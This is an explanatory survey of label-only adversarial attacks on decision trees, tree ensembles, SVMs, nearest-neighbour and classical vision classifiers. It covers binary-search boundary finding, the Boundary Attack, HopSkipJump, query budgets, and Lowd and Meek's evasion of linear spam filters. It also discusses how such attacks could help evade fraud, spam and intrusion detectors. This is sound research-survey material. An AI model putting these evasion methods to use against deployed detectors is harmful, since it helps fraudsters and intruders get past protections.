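# Label-only adversarial attacks on decision trees, classical vision pipelines and other non-neural classifiers

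## What are non-neural classifiers, and what does it mean to attack one?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a card payment, to one of a fixed set of classes. Non-neural classifiers, which do this without a neural network, include decision trees and combinations of trees, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour methods, and older image-recognition systems built on features that engineers designed. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that alters the returned class, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A label-only attack, also called a decision-based or hard-label attack, uses no information about the classifier except the class it returns. These attacks target classifiers that have already been trained; tampering with the training data is a separate subject.

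*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier as a function f that gives the input x one score per class, followed by a rule that returns the class with the highest score, c(x) = argmax f(x)ᵢ. The review cautions that these scores are very often not probabilities, even when papers treat them as probabilities. An adversarial example is an input x* = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is an input that the classifier labels correctly, δ is the perturbation, and c(x*) differs from c(x₀). In the review's example, a neural network labels a picture of a bagel as a piano after a change that people cannot see. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen class, such as piano. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same.

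The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where the returned class changes. The smallest perturbation for an input is the shortest step that changes its class.

### How the main families reach an answer

An invented card payment can illustrate most of these models. It has two features, the amount and the distance from the cardholder's home, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The amount is 0.62 and the distance is 0.35. The classes are "fraud" and "genuine".

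A decision tree is a set of nested if-then-else rules. Each interior node compares one feature with a threshold, and the path from the top ends in a leaf that holds the prediction (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*). Training usually builds the tree greedily, choosing at each node the feature and threshold that best separate the examples there. Suppose the rules are: if the amount is below 0.60, return "genuine"; otherwise, if the distance is below 0.30, return "genuine"; otherwise return "fraud". The example payment ends in the "fraud" leaf. Lowering its amount by 0.03, to 0.59, is enough to move it to a "genuine" leaf.

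A random forest consists of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, and returns the class that most of them return (some versions average the trees' scores instead). Suppose one tree returns "fraud" for amounts of 0.60 or more, a second for distances of 0.30 or more, and a third for amounts of 0.70 or more. The example payment gets two "fraud" answers and one "genuine", so the forest returns "fraud". An attacker needs to change the answer of only one of the first two trees to make the forest return "genuine".

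Gradient-boosted trees also combine many trees, but they are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the sum so far. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) gives the formula as F(x) = Σ η hₜ(x), where hₜ(x) is the number in the leaf that x reaches in tree t and η is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. A sigmoid function then turns F(x) into a probability. If three trees give 1.2, 0.5 and −0.9 for the example payment, and η is 0.5, then F(x) is 0.4 and the probability of fraud is about 60%. If a slightly lower amount moves the payment to a leaf with the value −0.4 in the first tree, F(x) drops to −0.4 and the probability to about 40%. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual software packages for gradient boosting. Forests and boosted trees are both called tree ensembles.

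A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes a weighted sum of the features and picks a class by the sign of the result. Training places the dividing line to leave a wide margin between the two classes. If the score is 2 × amount + distance − 1.5, the example payment gets 0.09, which is above zero, so the SVM labels it "fraud".

A kernel SVM replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to certain stored training examples, called support vectors. It might store one fraud at (0.70, 0.40) with weight +1 and one genuine payment at (0.50, 0.30) with weight −1, and use a similarity that falls off smoothly with distance. The example payment is closer to the stored fraud, so the sum is positive and the SVM classifies it as fraud. With dozens of support vectors, the boundary can bend around clusters of points.

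Nearest-neighbour classifiers need little training. They store the labelled examples, find the few closest to a new input, and return the most common class among them. If the three stored payments closest to a new payment are two frauds and one genuine, the classifier labels the new payment "fraud". An attacker can change that label by altering the payment until a second genuine example replaces one of the frauds among the nearest three.

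Hand-crafted image pipelines take a grid of pixels as input. One example is a pipeline that tells a handwritten 1 from a 7. The first step computes designed features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of the image. An encoding step then matches each patch to the closest of, say, 100 stock patterns and counts how often each pattern occurs. Finally, a conventional classifier, often a linear SVM, predicts the digit from the 100 counts. A 7 has more patches with horizontal edges than a 1, so higher counts for those patterns favor "7". The attacker can change only the pixels, so a perturbation affects the classifier only if it changes the counts produced by the first two steps.

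### Measuring the size of a change

Calling a change "small" requires a distance measure, and three are common. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest absolute change in any single feature.

A claim about the smallest perturbation means little unless it names the distance measure. Many changes would get the example payment past the linear SVM above. One lowers the amount by 0.05 and leaves the distance from home alone. Another lowers the amount by 0.03 and the distance from home by 0.04. Both succeed by bringing the score to −0.01. The first change measures 0.05 under L1, L2 and L-infinity. The second measures 0.07 under L1, 0.05 under L2 (the square root of 0.03² + 0.04²) and 0.04 under L-infinity. So the first is smaller under L1, the second is smaller under L-infinity, and they tie under L2.

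It also depends on the scale of the features. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 before measuring changes; otherwise, a change of one euro would count the same as one of one kilometre. Conventions also differ between papers. Li and colleagues report L2 as a root-mean-square normalised by the number of features, which is not comparable with the straight-line length reported elsewhere.

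### What the attacker can observe

The best-known attacks on neural networks use gradients. A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the loss would rise if that feature rose slightly. The Fast Gradient Sign Method computes the gradient once and shifts every feature by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x* = x + ε · sign(∇J). Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times and moves the result back within the permitted distance whenever it exceeds it. Both normally require white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the whole model.

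White-box access also helps against trees, because the attacker can read the thresholds and leaves directly. Chen and colleagues describe two such methods from 2016, neither of which uses a gradient. Papernot and colleagues start at the leaf that produced the original answer and search nearby for a leaf with a different class. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a form of exact optimisation, which finds the smallest perturbation for a tree ensemble but becomes slow for large models.

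With score-based access, the attacker sends inputs to the classifier and gets back scores or probabilities. Each input and its answer count as one query. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient by finite differences. They move one feature up and down by a tiny step h and divide the difference in loss by 2h. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) is the standard example. In *SHIELD-IDS*, a study of network intrusion detection, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) call ZOO realistic because an attacker can probe the detector's decision output. But the formula needs a loss that changes over such small steps, and a class label alone shows only whether the classifier was right or wrong. Other score-based attacks keep any step that lowers the score of the correct class, without estimating a gradient.

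Under label-only access, each query returns only a class, and the attacker uses the points where the class changes to guide the attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, crafts an altered input against it, and then tries that input on the target.

| Attack | What the attacker observes of the target | Does the target need usable gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, by gradient | The whole model | Yes |
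| White-box, by reading thresholds and leaves | The whole model | No |
| Score-based, by finite differences | Scores | In effect yes: scores must respond to a tiny step |
| Score-based, by direct search | Scores | No |
| Label-only | The returned class | No |
| Transfer | Its answer to the finished input | No, though the substitute often does |

Some non-neural classifiers have usable gradients. The linear SVM in the example has a slope of 2 in the amount and 1 in the distance at every point, and a kernel SVM with a smooth similarity function has a usable gradient too. Trees and tree ensembles have no usable gradient because their output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold. Nearest-neighbour votes are flat in the same way, and so is the output of an image pipeline whose encoding step assigns each patch to exactly one pattern.

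### Where these classifiers are in use

The best figures come from finance. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Transformers, the neural design behind large language models, came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees. In 2025, ECB supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that tree-based models were the main choice for both purposes and that neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection. None of the 13 banks had adopted generative AI for either purpose, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Singh and colleagues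 warn against generalising from so small a sample, but the results are consistent with the larger British survey.

Research on insurance and network security uses the same models. *TNF based Spectral Embedding for Effective Application of Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) classifies motor-insurance claims as fraud or non-fraud with five classifiers, all of them trees or tree ensembles. Zaman and Shahzad's intrusion detector combines a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, an SVM and logistic regression with one neural network.

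Trees have lost ground on accuracy. In June 2025, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, still found boosted trees to be strong contenders. Since then, tabular foundation models have taken the top places. These are neural networks, pretrained on large numbers of mostly synthetic tables, that use a new table's labelled rows to make predictions without retraining. In the October 2026 leaderboard reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a tuned ensemble of LightGBM models ranks 25th of 99 entries and its XGBoost counterpart 36th. These ranks overstate the gap somewhat, because the LightGBM entry still won 62% of its comparisons with other methods on individual datasets.

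Trees did better in two broader comparisons. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the best model of each type on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees won on 31.6%, conventional neural networks on 33.9%, and the foundation model TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees also ran much faster than the neural networks and did better where features were heavily skewed. That study used default settings and an older version of TabPFN. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) found that foundation models matched or beat other models on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks led on larger tables, and on tasks where the model must handle entities absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Payment records easily exceed 100,000 rows, so it is not surprising that banks still use trees.

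### The inference from missing gradients

A model without gradients can still be attacked, even though gradient attacks cannot run on it. An adversary can read the model's thresholds, search using its scores or only its labels, or craft the input on another model. Some people have nevertheless inferred that a model without gradients is safe. Chen and colleagues identified this belief in 2019, and it still appears in published work. Zaman and Shahzad call boosted trees "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries" and add them to their detector partly for that reason.

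Experiments support this, though unevenly. Chen and colleagues ran a label-only attack on boosted ensembles of 200 trees, trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The attack changed the predicted class with perturbations that look like faint noise. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports attacks on small single trees trained on criminal-justice and credit data, where accuracy fell by at least 60% for every tree but one. In Zaman and Shahzad's results, an undefended random forest drops from 99.6% accuracy to 79.5% under attack. That figure is only a rough guide, because their logistic regression scores higher under attack than on clean data, which suggests that the two tests used different samples. They give no result under attack for XGBoost or LightGBM alone, the models their claim is about.

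Some tree ensembles do withstand attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on a corrected version of the same 2017 traffic data. Under a score-based attack with the largest permitted change, a random forest still caught 99.8% of the altered malicious traffic and XGBoost caught 99.3%. The result was unexpected, and the paper called the ensembles robust within its limits on the attacker only after solving the evasion problem exactly, using the method of Kantchelian and colleagues. The ensembles' lack of gradients could not have shown that they were robust, because they would have lacked gradients even if the exact search had found evasions everywhere.

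## Why does a label-only attack work on any classifier?

A label-only attack doesn't need gradients because two inputs with different labels are enough to find a place where the class changes. Suppose the classifier labels the original input x₀ "fraud", and let x₁ be any input that gets another label, such as a genuine payment. The points on the straight line between them are x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀), with t running from 0 to 1. The label is "fraud" at t = 0 and something else at t = 1, so it must change at least once in between.

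To find a point where the label changes, the attacker repeatedly halves the line. They query the midpoint, which becomes the new near end if its label is still "fraud" and the new far end otherwise. The remaining line is half as long, and its ends still have different labels. Twelve queries shrink a line of length 4 to 4/4,096, or just under 0.001, and ten more make it about a thousand times shorter.

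The halving doesn't depend on how the classifier works. As it continues, the two ends close in on a single point, and every neighbourhood of that point contains both inputs labelled "fraud" and inputs that are not. This holds for a neural network, a decision tree, a lookup table or a clerk sorting payments by hand. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause write in *PopSkipJump* (2021) that label-only attacks can target "anything that can be queried often enough; in principle, even humans".

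The decision tree from the previous section labels the example payment, with amount 0.62 and distance 0.35, as fraud. Suppose the attacker also has a genuine payment at (0.20, 0.10). With seven queries along the line between the two, the attacker finds a "genuine" payment at about (0.597, 0.336), an L2 change of 0.027 from the original. Further halving would reduce the change to 0.023 but no lower, because the line crosses the boundary there. Lowering only the amount, to just under 0.60, takes a change of barely more than 0.02. To find it, the attacker has to leave the line and move along the boundary to a point closer to the original.

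Halving may also miss a nearer crossing on the line itself. Suppose the label is "fraud" up to t = 0.1, "genuine" from 0.1 to 0.2, "fraud" again up to 0.6, and "genuine" after that. The classifier labels the midpoint "fraud", so the attacker discards the first half, including the crossing at 0.1, and ends up at 0.6.

### What the argument assumes

The attacker must be able to query the classifier repeatedly, and the classifier must always give the same answer to the same input. The attacker also needs a starting point: an input of another class (or of the chosen class, in a targeted attack). They must be free to vary the input, because the binary search queries points between two real inputs. They also need a distance measure, unless any change of class will do.

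A label-only attack does not need gradients, scores, or any knowledge of the model, its type or its training data. It does not need the model's output to be continuous either. The label of every classifier, neural or not, is a step function that stays constant across a region and then jumps. A label-only attack already has to handle these jumps, so it is no harder to run on a classifier whose scores also jump.

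Three algorithms turn the argument into a practical attack. They differ mainly in how they choose the next move after reaching the boundary.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack to work well on large image classifiers. It starts from an image far from the original that the classifier already assigns to a different class, then moves toward the original. An untargeted attack starts from noise, redrawing all the pixels at random until the classifier returns a class other than the original one. A targeted attack starts from any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

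Each round begins with a sideways step. The attack adds random noise, scaled to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, then projects the result back onto the sphere around the original so that the distance stays the same. It queries the classifier, and if the new point's class is still wrong, it takes an inward step, moving a fraction ε of the way towards the original, and queries again. It keeps the resulting point if the class is still wrong and otherwise goes back and draws new noise. The distance never increases, and it falls with every successful inward step.

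The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. At a small enough scale, a smooth boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all small sideways steps should land on the wrong-class side. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack reduces δ. If half or more succeed, it increases δ. It tunes ε similarly, based on how often the inward steps succeed. ε usually has to shrink as the attack approaches the original, and the attack has converged when ε is practically zero.

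Brendel and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet dataset, and got results close to those of white-box attacks. Their median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. DeepFool is a white-box attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary.

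They also tested directly whether missing gradients matter. Defensive distillation is a training method that leaves a network's gradients close to zero, and it had seemed to stop gradient attacks. The Fast Gradient Sign Method failed completely on two distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded on both. On handwritten digits, its perturbations were only slightly larger than on the undefended network (a median squared change of 0.0042 instead of 0.0036). On small colour photographs, they were a little over twice as large by the same measure, so the defence may have helped somewhat there, but much less than the failed gradient attack suggested.

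### Minimising the distance along a direction

Finite differences fail on labels, because a tiny step almost never changes the label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, get around this by measuring a distance instead of a label. For a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which c(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ c(x₀).

g(θ) is the distance from the original input, in the direction θ, at which the class first changes. If the class never changes, g(θ) is infinite. The attack searches for the direction with the smallest g, and the altered input is the point at that distance in that direction.

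The linear SVM from the previous section shows how g varies with direction. Its score for the example payment is 0.09, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. If the attacker lowers only the distance from home, g is 0.09. If they lower only the amount, which has twice the weight, g is 0.045. The best direction lowers both, with the amount falling twice as fast, and gives a g of about 0.040. In each case the label stays "fraud" until the boundary, so the attacker could not tell from the label alone which direction is best.

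To measure g the first time, the attack queries points at equal intervals along the direction until the label changes, then runs a binary search within the last interval. A binary search over the whole line would take fewer queries but could miss the first crossing, as in the earlier example. The scan can also miss it if a region of another class is thinner than the interval. The attack usually starts in the direction of a known example of another class, so that the scan is sure to end. Later measurements take fewer queries because each new direction is close to the last. The attack starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until it has a point on each side of the boundary, and then runs a binary search between them.

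With g measurable, finite differences work again. The attack draws a random direction u, nudges θ by a small amount β (0.005 in the experiments), and computes

ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u.

It averages 20 such estimates, moves θ in the opposite direction to reduce g, and repeats. Cheng and colleagues prove that if g is smooth, the number of rounds needed to reach a point where g is nearly flat grows in proportion to the number of features. That point may be only a local minimum. A weaker guarantee holds if g has kinks but its slope is bounded. They also ran the attack on boosted trees, where it is doubtful that g is smooth.

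Measuring g for each random direction takes many queries. A later version, Sign-OPT, needs only one, which checks the label at the old distance g(θ) in the new direction. If the class has changed, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner; if not, it generally does so later. This gives only the sign of the difference between the two distances, but the attacker can try many more directions with the same number of queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps this test and adds momentum, a standard optimisation technique that carries part of each earlier move into the next. The resulting attack was more query-efficient than 13 earlier ones on image classifiers.

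### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, estimates which way the boundary faces. It starts with a halving search that ends at a point xₜ on the boundary, or very near it. It then draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, takes a tiny step of size δ in each, and queries the result. The estimate is

(1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b,

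where φ is +1 if the class at that point differs from the original class and −1 if it does not. Directions that lead into the other class count as they are, and directions that lead back count in reverse. Their sideways parts tend to cancel, and what remains points straight across the boundary, along what geometers call the normal.

Four samples can show the effect. Suppose the attacker is at the point where the decision tree switches from "fraud" to "genuine", at an amount of 0.60. Steps in the directions (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8) lower the amount, and the tree returns "genuine". Steps in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) raise it, and the tree returns "fraud", so the attacker flips the signs of these two directions. The average of the four resulting directions is (−0.75, −0.25). This estimate is within 20 degrees of the correct direction, (−1, 0), which lowers the amount and leaves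 the distance unchanged.

The attack then steps along the estimated normal, deeper into the other class, and finds the boundary again by repeated halving on the line back to the original. Together, these two moves can bring the attacker closer to the original, even though the first leads away from the boundary. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line at 1, and the attacker is at (1, 1), a distance of 1.41 away. A step of length 1 along the normal leads to (2, 1). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 0.5), which is only 1.12 away. Another step of length 1 brings the distance to 1.03, and the smallest possible is 1. In the actual attack, the first step is as long as the current distance from the original, and later steps are shorter. If a step lands back in the original class, the attack halves its length until it does not.

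The halving never ends exactly on the boundary, so if the random steps are much shorter than the remaining gap, every sample gets the same label and the average is meaningless. Chen and colleagues therefore tie the step length δ to the precision of the halving. They also subtract the average of the φ values from each φ before summing, which reduces the error when most samples fall on one side. The number of samples starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

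The theory behind HopSkipJump assumes a smooth classifier. The gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the original class must have a gradient that changes gradually and is never zero on the decision boundary, where the gap itself is zero. Under these conditions, the expected estimate of the boundary's normal direction approaches the true one as the probe size δ shrinks. An idealised version of the attack that uses the exact gradient also converges to a point where no small move along the boundary brings it closer to the original input. The attack uses only labels, so it can run when these conditions fail, but it may perform worse. The theory does not cover trees, because their scores are flat except where they jump.

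### How many queries the attacks need

The Boundary Attack, the first of these attacks, needed an extremely large number of queries. Brendel and colleagues counted how often each method had to run ResNet-50, averaging over 20 images. A forward pass computes a prediction, which is one query for a label-only attacker, and a backward pass computes a gradient. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes. That last count is for running the attack until it stopped improving, and it produced imperceptible perturbations much earlier.

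Two years later, Chen and colleagues compared the three algorithms at equal numbers of queries. The table gives the median L2 distance for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | Minimising g(θ) | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

Each image in this test has 150,528 pixel values, so a distance of 2.30 is an average change of about 1.5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A distance of 36.86 is about 24 steps, which is plainly visible. HopSkipJump did best at every query budget. Minimising g did better than the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but worse at 20,000. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

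By 2026, some untargeted attacks needed only dozens of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, at most 5% of the pixel's range, and searches for the best pattern of ups and downs. On ResNet-50, it succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 97.5% within 1,000. On four commercial image-labelling services, one version succeeded on between 75% and 100% of images under the same 5% limit, with a median of 21 to 23 queries per success.

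The advantage over older attacks is harder to judge. In the same comparison, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images with 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had found a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 at that budget, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so at least half of their images were well within the 5% limit. The images and settings differed, but a gap this wide suggests that HopSkipJump performed worse in Liu and colleagues' tests than it could have, though this does not affect the figures for their own attack.

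The attack also needs fewer queries partly because it uses knowledge about images. It chooses its first direction from the frequency patterns in the photograph, because neural networks tend to be sensitive to noise with similar patterns, and it flips neighbouring pixels in groups. A row of payment data has no neighbouring pixels, so the low query counts are weak evidence of how many queries an attack on a tree trained on such data would need.

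Networks trained on adversarial examples remain harder to attack. With 1,000 queries, the two versions of the attack succeeded on about half of the images against such a network on ImageNet, and on a little over a fifth against one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Targeted attacks also still need many queries. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave their attack 5,000 queries and one example of the target class. It succeeded on 81% of images on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 40% on ImageNet. Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attack, it succeeded on 5.7%.

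### Running an attack and finding a small change

The halving argument proves that a label-only attack on any classifier that meets the assumptions will return an input of another class, but it does not prove that the change will be small. The length of the perturbation found is an upper bound on the length of the smallest one that changes the class, and the argument does not limit how loose that bound can be.

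No number of queries can close this gap in general. Suppose an attack sends 10,000 queries and returns a perturbation of length 0.5. A second classifier could give the same 10,000 answers but return another class in a tiny region right beside the original input, where none of the queries fell. The same attack, making the same random choices, would send the second classifier the same queries and return the same perturbation, although a far smaller one exists. Random search is very unlikely to find such a region when there are many features. With 20 features scaled from 0 to 1, a cube with sides of 0.1 fills only one part in 10²⁰ of the input space.

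Real classifiers are not designed to hide small regions with a different label, and label-only attacks on neural networks do find small changes that alter the label. However, they don't reliably find the smallest. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and got two quite different perturbations of similar size. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, compares four strong existing attacks and a new one at 30,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, the smallest change that any of the four existing attacks found for an image had an average L2 size of 2.26. Including the new attack lowered that average to 1.44, so the best changes from the existing attacks were, on average, over 50% larger than they needed to be.

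No attack was best on every network. CGBA, a geometric attack, had the best overall results on three of the seven ImageNet networks and the worst on three others. HopSkipJump led on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks. Duwe and colleagues suggest that attacks that exploit a particular boundary shape do badly where the boundary is shaped differently. Since the ranking can reverse from one neural network to another, there is little reason to expect it to hold for trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

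*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves that an attacker may need many queries against one non-neural classifier. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning method and the data distribution, but not the training examples. After sending some queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for perturbing every future input. To succeed, the rule must fool the classifier at a rate that is at least a fixed fraction of the best white-box attack's rate.

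The proof is a counting argument. An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can receive at most 2^q different sets of answers, and so can choose among at most that many rules. If each rule works on only a small fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs at least about log₂(1/p) queries. Głuch and Urbanke apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses one neighbour, on an artificial task with points along two parallel lines. The number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, because the boundary at each place depends only on the examples nearby, and an attacker who queries one place learns nothing about the boundary elsewhere. The theorem does not cover an attacker who keeps querying around one chosen input, as the three algorithms do, and nearest-neighbour classifiers may be much easier for that attacker to fool.

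### When an assumption fails

Random answers do the most damage to the halving step. One wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half that contains the crossing, and later queries can't recover it. If the classifier gives a random wrong label 5% of the time, a search of twelve queries has a 46% chance of including at least one error. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect on a network that reads handwritten digits. With 5% of labels changed at random, HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022 (an L2 distance scaled by image size), and with 10% it rose to 0.036. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer reduced these medians to 0.007 and 0.013, respectively.

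PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, handles the noise better. It assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, and it estimates the curve's position, steepness and noise level as the answers come in. It sends each query where the answer should be most informative, then calculates how many samples it needs to estimate the normal. The median perturbation stayed at 0.006 at both noise levels, with about a third more queries than ordinary HopSkipJump used. Under heavier noise, an attack could take a million queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that deliberately randomise a network's answers, for example by adding noise to the input or cropping it at random. These defences gave almost no extra protection, because the randomness meant the attack needed more queries but did not move the boundary.

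A refusal to answer has a milder effect, because all three algorithms keep a misclassified altered input throughout. An attacker who loses access still has the best one found so far, though its perturbation is larger than they wanted. How much a rate limit matters depends on how many queries the attack needs. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take 11 hours and 1,000 take about half a minute.

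An operator can also look for many nearly identical inputs. Liu and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, Blacklight, against six earlier attacks. It detected five every time and the sixth in 95% of runs, after an average of between 2 and 11 queries. But it never detected a modified version of their own attack, so this kind of detection is not a dependable way to enforce a refusal.

The attack cannot begin without an input that the classifier labels differently. No such input exists if the classifier returns the same class for every input. More often, another class exists but is hard to find by blind search. Duwe and colleagues explain that a random search stalls when all its samples have the same label, because there is no way to rank them. Their attack then samples more widely until a sample gets a different label.

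Targeted attacks are harder because they must reach one particular class. Yuan and colleagues tested directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. On ImageNet, 0.5% of these directions reached the target class when the ups and downs came from a random image of another class, and 10% did when they came from an image of the target class. The second figure is still low because these directions ignore how far each pixel should move. A straight line to an image of the target class always reaches that class, because it ends at that image. An attacker who already has an example of the target class, such as a genuine payment of their own, therefore has a starting point.

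Images are easy to vary because the average of two photographs is still a grid of pixels that the classifier will accept. But the average of two payment records may contain a fractional number of transactions or a country that does not exist. If the system rejects such a record, the attacker gets no label for it and has to search among valid records instead.

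## What can be guaranteed for linear and convex classifiers?

For a linear classifier, an attacker who sees only labels can find the smallest perturbation to any chosen precision and prove that no smaller one exists. The proof is possible because the attacker knows in advance that the boundary is flat, so a few crossings determine all of it and no small region of another class can be hidden beside the original input. Researchers developed such attacks on spam filters and watermark detectors more than ten years before the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump applied label-only attacks to large neural networks.

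### Recovering a flat boundary from labels

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a filter and sees which ones it blocks. The spammer has one blocked message and one that gets through, and wants the smallest change that gets the blocked one through. The filter is linear, meaning it blocks a message x if the weighted sum w · x exceeds a threshold T. Doubling all the weights and the threshold leaves every label the same, so the spammer can learn only their relative sizes from the labels, which is enough to locate the boundary.

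Suppose the class changes where 3a + 4b = 10 and the original input is at (0, 0). The attacker knows the boundary is a straight line but doesn't know its equation. A search along the a-axis finds a crossing at 3.33, and one along the b-axis finds a crossing at 2.5. Each feature's weight is inversely proportional to its crossing distance, so the weights are proportional to 1/3.33 = 0.3 and 1/2.5 = 0.4. The boundary is therefore 0.3a + 0.4b = 1, which is the same line. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, in the direction (0.3, 0.4), and ends at (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2 from the original.

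If the attacker first queries the point at 8 on each axis and confirms that the class has changed, halving the interval 13 times per axis locates each crossing to within 0.001. This takes 28 queries in all, none of them near (1.2, 1.6).

Lowd and Meek's algorithm must also handle weights that are negative or zero. It starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted message. The label must flip at some step, and the feature changed at that step has a non-zero weight. The algorithm then uses binary search along this feature to find a point almost on the boundary, and moves one unit away from the boundary. From there it searches along every other feature in both directions, lengthening the step until the label changes and then using binary search to find the boundary. In the example, a point one unit of a away from the line is 0.75 units of b away from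 it, so b weighs 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as much as a. If even a very long step in either direction leaves the label unchanged, the algorithm treats the weight as zero.

Lowd and Meek prove that this method recovers each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. The number of queries per feature grows with the logarithm of 1/ε because the searches are binary.

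Lowd and Meek measure changes by a weighted L1 distance, Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|, where the coefficient aᵢ is the distance added by changing feature i by one unit. Under this measure, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest ratio of classifier weight (in absolute value) to aᵢ. If every coefficient is 1, the attacker in the example should raise b by 2.5 and leave a unchanged, because the point (1.2, 1.6) is at a distance of 2.8. The attacker can use the same recovered weights for both distance measures. For the weighted L1 distance, Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can always get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum.

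Many spam filters record only whether each word is present, so an attacker cannot run a binary search on a feature's value. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, and no known method is efficient in all cases. Evasion is easier. The attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and repeatedly tries to undo one of its differences from the spam, or to replace two differences with one new one. When every such step would cause the filter to reject the message, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences needed to get past the filter.

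Lowd and Meek tested this second algorithm on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median result was within 17% of the minimum in every setting, and the worst was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 with a list of 1,000 random words to 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary. Few spammers could send 261,000 test messages unnoticed. These figures exclude the 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other in which the attack never found a first feature to work with.

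### From flat boundaries to convex regions

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to every two-class classifier for which at least one class fills a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere, and classifiers whose "malicious" region is convex with any number of flat sides.

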